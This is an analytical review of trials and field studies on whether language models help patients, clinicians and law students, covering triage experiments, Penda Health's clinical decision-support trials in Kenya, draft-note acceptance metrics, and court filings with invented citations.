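Random errors in practitioners' ratings lower the correlation with benchmark scores but not the average marks, so they can't explain why models do worse on patients' records than on exam questions. Researchers could find the cause of a low correlation by having more practitioners rate the same outputs. If the correlation rises as the ratings become more reliable, random errors were at least part of the problem. If it stays low, the benchmark is probably at fault.

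## Experiments with people who use the model's answers

Doctors' and lawyers' ratings measure the quality of a model's answers, but how much the model helps depends on how people use those answers. Researchers can test this by giving a model to a random group of people and comparing their work with that of people without one. Most of these experiments use invented cases so that mistakes harm nobody. In the best-known medical experiment, members of the public gained nothing from using models that could answer most of the questions correctly. In three legal experiments, students who used a model did better work or finished sooner.

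### Members of the public with invented symptoms

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in autumn 2024. Each participant read a case written as if they were the patient, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the ten cases until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case, and an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list.

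Participants in three groups used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the internet. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
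|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Participants without a model | 47% | about 43% |

The models therefore made participants significantly worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. (The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.)

The fall from 95% to 34% probably overstates how much worse participants did than the models alone. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so listing more conditions gave more chances to be right. Participants listed only 1.33 on average, and the models may well have listed more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each participant and model gave one answer, and accuracy fell by about 13 points. The models alone also chose the wrong level of care nearly half the time. Llama 3 was right in 48.8% of cases, not detectably better than the people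 using it.

### What went wrong in the conversations

In the chats, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 95% when they were given the full case. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

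The models made mistakes too. In two chats, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended that someone in the UK call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage case to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the participant sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of a haemorrhage. A doctor would have asked about that. Even without that detail, GPT-4o should have responded to a severe headache and a stiff neck with more than advice to rest.

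Participants also left out some of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

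### MedQA scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether MedQA could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their cases and compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching case. The scores and results were largely uncorrelated. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right.

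This finding is mostly about differences between topics, for example whether a model that answers gallstone questions well also helps people with gallstones. Three models are too few to show whether those with higher MedQA scores help people more. Some topics also had very few questions, such as tinnitus, which had six, so a single answer changed its score by 17 points.

The ranking of the three models depended on the measure. When the models were tested without users, Llama 3's answers included relevant conditions most often. In chats with users, Command R+'s answers did. But people who used GPT-4o named relevant conditions most often in their final answers, and people who used Command R+ did so least often. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

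A developer could avoid the cost of recruiting people by having a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 chats, with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. How often they named a relevant condition in a given case was unrelated to how often the human participants did.

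### Splitting the fall from 95% to 34%

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues used this experiment's data to estimate how much each difference between a benchmark and real use contributed to the fall. They started with the benchmark's conditions and changed one at a time.

| Conditions | Relevant condition named | Drop in points |
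|---|---|---|
| The model gets the doctors' full description in one message | 95% | |
| The model gets a patient's own description in one message | 83% | 12 |
| The patient and the model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two types. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that real users write as clearly as the doctors who wrote the cases. Researchers can test these by comparing a sample of real conversations with the benchmark's, and building the benchmark from real conversations would remove the problem. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, for example that users accept a correct answer and that accepting it makes them healthier. To test these, researchers need data on what people did and what happened to them. By this count, task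 assumptions account for 31 points of the fall and outcome assumptions for 30, so better benchmarks could close only about half the gap.

The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that doctors exchanging several messages with the model would get a relevant condition 90% of the time. Nobody measured this, but it would change the first two drops as follows:

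| Order of changes | Drop from patients' wording | Drop from several messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording first | 95 − 83 = 12 | 83 − 64 = 19 | 31 |
| Several messages first | 90 − 64 = 26 | 95 − 90 = 5 | 31 |

The total stays at 31 points only because both changes come before the patient's decision. Moving that decision to the start would also change the even split between task and outcome assumptions. Patients named a relevant condition about 53% as often as the models mentioned one (34 / 64). If that ratio also held when the model had the full case, patients would name a relevant condition about 50% of the time (0.53 × 95). Outcome assumptions would then account for about 45 of the 61 points and task assumptions for about 16.

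The drop from 83% to 64% is surprising, since extra messages give patients a chance to add symptoms. One possible reason is that people in chats often asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the model answered those without listing other conditions.

Patients' decisions also account for only part of the last drop, because the 64% counts a chat as successful if a relevant condition appears anywhere in it, even among several wrong ones. A benchmark that penalised wrong suggestions, or scored only the model's strongest recommendation, would give a lower score before any patient made a decision. It might therefore capture more than half of the gap.

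There is little other evidence on how often people follow a model's medical advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of self-diagnosis mostly measured what people said they intended to do.

### Newer models

All three models in Bean and colleagues' experiment are now obsolete. Newer ones might ask for missing symptoms more often or explain more clearly which suggestion is most likely, but researchers need to test this with people.

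The closest thing to a repeat is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, it compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and compares both groups with their own first guesses, the model alone and doctors. The results don't seem to have been published yet.

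*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which covered 5,960 adults in the United States on the Google Health App, offers some indirect evidence. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that takes people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as about as safe as the chatbot's, but more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances. People who used the agents also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

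A model that guides the conversation may therefore get more of the kind of information that participants left out in Bean and colleagues' study. But everyone in the Google study used some kind of AI, and the study measured ratings and feelings, so it can't show whether the agents led to better diagnoses or care.

### Doctors and medical students

People with medical knowledge can also fail to use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite two studies of doctors. In a randomised trial from 2024, Goh and colleagues found that a model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases. Brodeur and colleagues found that doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and that both groups did worse than the model alone.

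A doctor who always ignores a more accurate model gains nothing from it, as in the first section's example. The two studies suggest that real doctors behave somewhat like this, perhaps because they have already reached a diagnosis before they read the model's.

Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. The researchers randomly assigned half of 68 students to use a model on written cases. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The largest difference was on granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85% of students with the model and none of the others identified.

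The students could describe a case in medical terms, which many patients can't, but they knew too little about rare diseases to have a firm opinion. They may therefore have been ideally placed to benefit from the model's answers. Bean and colleagues used cases of common conditions, for which the NHS website is already a good source, and note that results might differ for rarer ones.

### Law students with GPT-4

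The legal trials measured the quality and speed of written work. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz recruited students at the University of Minnesota in 2023, and 59 completed the experiment. The students watched about two hours of training videos and practised with GPT-4, then did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. Each student used GPT-4 for two tasks and no AI for the other two. For each task, one researcher marked all the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

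| Task | Time limit | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start a lawsuit | 5 hours | +0.17 | −24% |
| House-painting contract | 2 hours | +0.24 | −32% |
| Page of an employee handbook | 1 hour | +0.07 | −21% |
| Memo advising a client | 5 hours | −0.07 | −12% |

The largest improvement in quality was about a quarter of a grade point, less than the difference between a B and a B+. On the tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the weakest students' work improved the most, while fast and slow workers saved about the same amount of time. GPT-4 helped least with the memo, which required students to read four cases and apply them to the client's problem.

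The instructions may have kept the quality gains small. Choi and colleagues told students to imagine a client worried about fees, and to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. A student who reached that point sooner with GPT-4 was supposed to stop then, so a potential gain in quality became a gain in speed. Students also recorded their own times, and 22 people dropped out and had to be replaced.

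Small gains are still roughly what one would expect from Martínez's low ranking of GPT-4's bar exam essays, but OpenAI's original claim about the whole exam suggested a much bigger improvement.

### Reasoning models and legal research tools

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared the work of 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan on six legal tasks, done with each of two newer AI systems and without AI. The systems were o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a product from the legal research company vLex that looks up legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts.

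LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results from the first version of the paper:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Invented facts or sources, in all work | 11 | 3 |

Students without AI invented about as much as those with Vincent AI. The published paper reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks, which are larger than the other figures would imply. If productivity means quality divided by time, o1-preview's largest quality gain (28%) and largest time saving (28%) would together raise it by 78% (1.28 / 0.72 = 1.78). The researchers may have averaged the students' individual ratios, and a few very fast students can raise that average considerably.

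Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks, but the evidence on whether either system made the work more accurate was mixed. Accuracy improved most clearly when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document the researchers had supplied. Neither system improved the one contract in the trial, a non-disclosure agreement, although contract drafting had been GPT-4's best task in the earlier experiment.

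Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research. Schwarcz and colleagues state that OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their systems but no money.

### Work after the AI is taken away

In April 2026, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published a trial of whether using AI early in a project leaves students less able to reason without it later. About 100 Minnesota students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law in four stages, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes in detail:

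- They had 75 minutes to summarise the law from five supplied sources. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- They spent ten minutes on six multiple-choice questions, without AI or the sources.
- They had an hour to apply the law to a client's problem. Nobody used AI, but everyone could consult their own summary.
- Everyone then used Gemini to revise the resulting memo in 20 minutes.

Students who used Gemini wrote summaries 50% to 70% better than those of students without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers had predicted that the Gemini users would do worse once they no longer had the AI, but these students did better on a client's problem.

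In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says that Gemini helped students understand the rules, and that their advantage disappears when the analysis controls for the quality of their summaries. But the advantage would also disappear if Gemini had given them better summaries to work from without improving their understanding. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding. According to the abstract, reprinted in the blog post *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), early use of AI did not reduce students' scores on those questions, but the abstract does not report an increase. A six-question test might also have missed a small improvement.

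In the final stage, weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time let Gemini make carefully chosen wording less precise. That may be right, but chance would produce a similar pattern. Some memos had probably received high marks partly through luck, and these would tend to score lower when marked again even if Gemini had done no harm. The experiment had no comparison group that revised without AI, which would have separated the two explanations.

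### Why law students gained and patients did not

The choice of model doesn't explain the different results. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), the advance registration of the second legal trial, states that vLex built Vincent AI on GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the public. vLex had added legal sources and prompts to it.

The law students knew more about how to use a model than Bean and colleagues' participants did. Choi and colleagues taught their students to assess a problem themselves first, then break it into parts and give GPT-4 the relevant rules. Bednar and colleagues told students to check Gemini's summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions. Schwarcz argues that legal training itself also helps, because lawyers learn to probe ambiguous answers and ask for counterarguments. Those participants in Bean and colleagues'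 study had no such preparation, and many accepted or rejected suggestions almost at random.

Most of the legal tasks also came with the necessary facts and sources in writing. In the Gemini trial, students uploaded all five sources, so the model had everything it needed. The patients' cases were in writing too, but participants usually retold them in their own words and left things out. People with real symptoms have no document to upload, although they may remember their own pain better than a case they have just read.

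Law students also had time to correct mistakes, up to five hours for some tasks. The patients' task was much shorter, judging by the £2.25 participants received.

The trials also scored different things. Law students could hand in an edited version of the model's draft and get credit for its clear writing and organisation, while patients were scored only on whether they identified the right condition or level of care. The legal trials found much less consistent gains in accuracy, which is closer to what the patient study measured. The two fields therefore differ less than the headline results suggest.

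No trial changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A useful experiment would give half the participants in a patient study an hour's training, or a model that prompts them for missing symptoms before it answers.

The legal results suggest that better models help users more. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that recent tools led to better work than earlier ones, and the largest quality gain in each trial increased from GPT-4 to o1-preview to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Exam scores rose over the same period, so they might predict this benefit. But each trial used different tasks and marking, and three trials are too few to establish a correlation.

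None of these legal trials involved members of the public with their own legal problems. Much like Bean and colleagues' participants, a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction has no training and no way of knowing which facts matter. Ernie 5.0's low score on the consultation tasks in *PLAWBENCH* suggests that some models would not ask the tenant for those facts.

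## Trials and records from working clinics and law practices

The previous section's experiments mostly used invented cases, so they could not show what happens to real patients and clients. The fullest evidence about patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship, diagnose and treat most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends an officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. The officer makes the final decision. Researchers have studied the tool three times, first by reviewing its advice, then by counting errors in officers' notes, and then by following patients after their visits.

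### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

In the first version, officers clicked a button when they wanted advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had 30 Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had requested advice. The doctors judged 99% of the responses to be in line with local guidelines and found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one case, GPT-4o expanded "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

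The doctors considered 115 responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, most often because of an unsuitable drug. In 67 of these cases (58%), the officer's final record fully or partly reflected the advice. The researchers report that officers took up helpful advice in only 22% of cases, and conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice.

That comparison is less alarming than it looks. The 22% seems to include visits in which the officer's plan was risky but GPT-4o gave no useful advice about it. Without those visits, the figure is about 25%. More importantly, the researchers later re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer follows that kind of advice by doing nothing, but has to change a diagnosis or a prescription to follow helpful advice. Officers changed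 nothing in 62% of all visits, so their tendency to keep their original plans could by itself explain much of the gap.

The review had no comparison group of visits without the tool, and follow-up found no patient injuries from the harmful advice. Still, the review shows that leaving the final decision to a clinician is an unreliable safeguard.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background. Each time an officer finished part of the record, the new version showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer had to acknowledge a red one before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied its introduction at 15 clinics, where half of the officers, chosen at random, received it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the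 study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

Doctors read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits and marked the errors without knowing which officers had the tool. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
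|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | about 28% | about 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | about 35% | about 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | about 57% | about 49% |

These error rates are very high. They may have inflated the reported reductions, as may the unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, according to *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco. High error rates matter more for the absolute numbers than for the percentages. One of those absolute numbers is the estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda.

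Another weakness of the percentages is that the doctors saw only the notes. If an officer examined a child's ears but didn't write it down, the doctors could count that as an error. The tool encouraged officers to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The doctors also agreed only moderately on which visits contained errors.

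Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care, because those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely than others to do so (7.9% against 12.3%).

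The size of the effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could be chance. Penda then made the tool respond faster, had respected colleagues promote it, coached officers individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction was 13%. GPT-4o's benchmark scores could not have predicted this change, because the model was the same in both periods. Penda had chosen GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice is hard to use if it arrives after the patient has left for the pharmacy.

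### The randomised trial

The third study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that each officer's patients were assigned as a group. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025. The trial excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival.

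The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that within 14 days a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the tool.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio, with the tool against without | Margin of error |
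|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Correct use of antibiotics for fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The panel's ratings of 2,000 visits were clearly better with the tool, but the rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly: 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

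Antibiotic spending was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

Officers may have missed some of the benefit by not following the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%. In 72% of cases, the panel thought the officer's response was not clinically justified.

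Agweyu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and that two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in it.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted odds ratio favours using it. The odds of failure are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not, so the raw odds ratio is

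(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08.

After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, it is 0.77. A reversal like this can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 failed (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4.0%) |
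| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 failed (1.0%) |
| *Both clinics* | 98 of 4,000 failed (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 failed (1.8%) |

At each clinic, patients do better with the tool. Patients seen with the tool do worse overall only because most of them attend the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.75, although the unadjusted odds ratio is above 1.

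Patients from Penda's clinics were also split unevenly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic provided 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic provided 2% of those seen with the tool and 13% of the others. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to return regardless of who treated them, the raw comparison would have made the tool look worse than it was. Differences between individual officers could have had the same effect.

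The adjusted result is the better guide, and it was the trial's main analysis, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to data with only 196 failures, about two per officer. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates are not independent.

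### Why the trial leaves room for a benefit

The margin of error for the odds of treatment failure runs from 45% lower to 8% higher (odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They conclude that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but it would be more accurate to say that the trial did not establish a reduction.

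The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from any advice to clinicians. If the tool lowers the odds of failure by 23%, as the adjusted estimate suggests, a trial of this size would miss the effect about 70% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 40,000 patients. The researchers were advised that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000, and they decided not to extend the trial.

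For the same reason, the trial could not rule out rare harms from the tool. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went to hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool.

Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting a referral. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, which the officer says she would otherwise have missed. An infant sent home with such a defect might seem well for more than 14 days, and would then count as a success. But nobody can know what the officer would have done without the tool, which is why trials are necessary.

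### Doctors who had examined the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared written notes with direct knowledge of the patient. In early 2025, 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, each saw a community health worker, who wrote a plan for tests and treatment, received feedback from a model and then revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the patient without seeing either plan, and later rated both without being told which was which. The study therefore measures the quality of the plans, not their effect on health.

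After seeing the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The doctors saw little improvement, finding errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans with missing drugs fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. These ratings exclude the first weeks of the study, when doctors always saw the original plan first because of a software error.

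Three academic doctors then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients, two doctors for each patient. The researchers chose these patients because the clinic's doctors had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had rated the two plans very differently.

| Judgement of the same 59 patients' plans | Academic doctors, who read the notes | Clinic doctors, who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
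| Original plan had an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plan had an error | 48% | 90% |
| Original plan was less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan was less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic doctors' preference for the revised plans is too strong to be chance, while the clinic doctors had no clear preference. A sample of 59 unusual patients can't show how large the disagreement would be in general. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic doctors may have been right that this would prevent serious illness later. The clinic doctors had met the patients, and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs or thought that they had come for a different reason.

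### Laboratory tests and the model's advice

The researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections on patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom nobody had planned to test. The results provided a check that did not depend on either group's opinion.

After the model's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money, and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had advised confirming malaria with a test before treating it, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Health workers also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so testing 27 of them at random would find about three cases on average. The numbers are small, so the shortfall may be due to chance. The model's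 advice did not significantly improve the match between patients' test results and their planned treatment.

The clinic's doctors are also an imperfect standard, since their plans left out anaemia tests for nearly all the patients who turned out to be anaemic.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5 compare each recommendation with the doctor's plan. The original model made almost four recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers hardly filtered the advice, following 37% of the recommendations that brought the plans closer and 34% of those that moved them apart. Incomplete notes were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the symptoms, its advice on tests improved, but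 it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plans apart.

### How notes can improve while care does not

In both the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, doctors who read the notes found larger benefits than other measures showed.

Notes may become more complete without any change in care. For example, an officer might always tell parents to bring a child back if the fever lasts, but write that advice down only when AI Consult prompts them to.

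A model can also make a plan fit the notes better when the notes are wrong. For example, a health worker might record a mild cough without noticing that the child is breathing fast, and the model might then suggest a sensible plan for a mild cough. A reviewer reading the note would find nothing missing, but a doctor who had seen the child would suspect pneumonia.

Even a real improvement in a treatment plan may not change the patient's outcome. Most people who visit a clinic with a minor infection recover whatever the clinician does. Some patients get worse despite good treatment, and some can't afford the drug that the improved plan recommends.

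A rough calculation shows how small the remaining effect could be. Suppose that officers' mistakes cause half of the 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients at Penda, and that the tool prevents 13% of the failures they cause, matching the reduction in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found. Failures would fall from 20 to 18.7 per 1,000, and a trial would need about half a million patients to detect the difference reliably. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the 2025 study. The tool may well have reduced errors by as much as that study suggested, with an effect on patients too small for the trial to detect.

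These studies also can't show whether a model with higher benchmark scores would help patients more, because each tested the effect of a single tool. Penda's trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and newer models may give better advice. However, the trial suggests that the advice was not the main obstacle, since officers often disregarded alerts that the panel considered sound.

### Counting what clinicians leave unchanged

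Trials are slow and expensive, but clinics that use models to draft notes automatically collect another kind of evidence, the clinicians' corrections. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose using these corrections as a benchmark. Both work for Knowtex, a company that sells such a system. Their measure, called effort reduction, is

words of the draft that the clinician kept / all words in the draft.

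Across more than a million signed notes in 13 medical specialties, clinicians kept 97.99% of the drafted text, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The figure ranged from 96.8% in primary care and psychology to 98.9% in nephrology.

This measure has some real advantages. It comes from actual patients' notes, costs almost nothing to collect, and relies on clinicians who are legally responsible for what they sign. But it can't distinguish a good draft from one that nobody read carefully, as these invented examples of a 200-word draft show:

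| Draft | What the clinician does | Effort reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but wordy | Deletes 40 words | 80% |
| Names the left knee instead of the right | Corrects one word | 99.5% |
| Omits a penicillin allergy | Adds a sentence | 100% |
| Gives ten times the correct dose | Signs without noticing | 100% |

The safest draft gets the lowest score, and the most dangerous one gets full marks. Kang and Zhang count additions in a separate measure of completeness, so additions don't lower the score. In the first Kenyan study, officers' final records reflected more than half of the harmful advice, so it would be unwise to assume that clinicians catch every serious error in a draft.

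Kang and Zhang acknowledge most of these problems. They write that "acceptance is not correctness" and propose measuring how long clinicians spend reviewing each draft, since a long note signed within seconds has probably not been read. But they don't publish review times, completeness scores, the share of drafts that clinicians eventually signed, or the variation between visits. Without these, readers can't tell how much of the 97.99% is standard wording or text copied from the previous visit, which clinicians would have little reason to change. Clinicians who disliked the system and stopped using it also no longer contribute notes.

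The system also learns from each clinician's edits. That should make its drafts more useful, but it also favors text that clinicians leave unchanged, whether or not the text is right. The 97.99% figure is therefore weak evidence that the notes are accurate, though it is decent evidence that clinicians edit them little.

### Court filings with invented citations

In law, the most visible records of models at work are court cases in which judges noticed failures. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

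Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, so the total includes more than lawyers' mistakes.

The count proves that the problem is recurring, but it can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with a model's help. Five hundred faulty filings would be 1% of 50,000 such filings but only 0.01% of five million. The count is also incomplete, because a case enters the database only if someone checks the citations, the court addresses the problem and the decision becomes public. An invented citation in a letter to an opponent, or in a lawsuit that settles early, will probably never appear.

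A rise in the count could mean that models have become less reliable, that more people use them, or that judges have begun to check. Court decisions often don't identify the model or its version, so researchers can't compare models' failure rates with their scores on LegalBench. The cases also reflect people's failure to check documents before filing them as much as the models' errors.

A random sample of filings would be far more informative. Researchers could check every citation and ask the filers whether they had used a model. They could then compare the results with filings from before 2022, because lawyers made citation errors long before ChatGPT. This would still measure only one kind of harm, and it would miss benefits such as a case that a lawyer won because a model found a useful precedent, or a client who could afford a lawyer because the work took less time.

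### Field studies of lawyers

Very few studies have followed lawyers using models in their own practice. One exception is *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), in which Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave legal aid staff access to paid AI tools and asked how they used them. Most participants said they had become more productive. But people who have just received a new tool may overestimate how much it helps, and their reports can't show whether clients received better advice.

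No published study seems to have randomly assigned practising lawyers to work with or without a model and then tracked their clients' outcomes, so there is much less evidence for law than for medicine. Penda's two comparisons alone covered nearly 50,000 real visits, while the randomised legal experiments in the previous section involved fewer than 300 students working on invented problems.

Legal outcomes are harder to study than medical ones. A clinic can phone a patient after two weeks, but a lawsuit may last for years, and its result depends on the facts, the judge and the other side's lawyer. Confidentiality also makes it hard for researchers to see a firm's documents.

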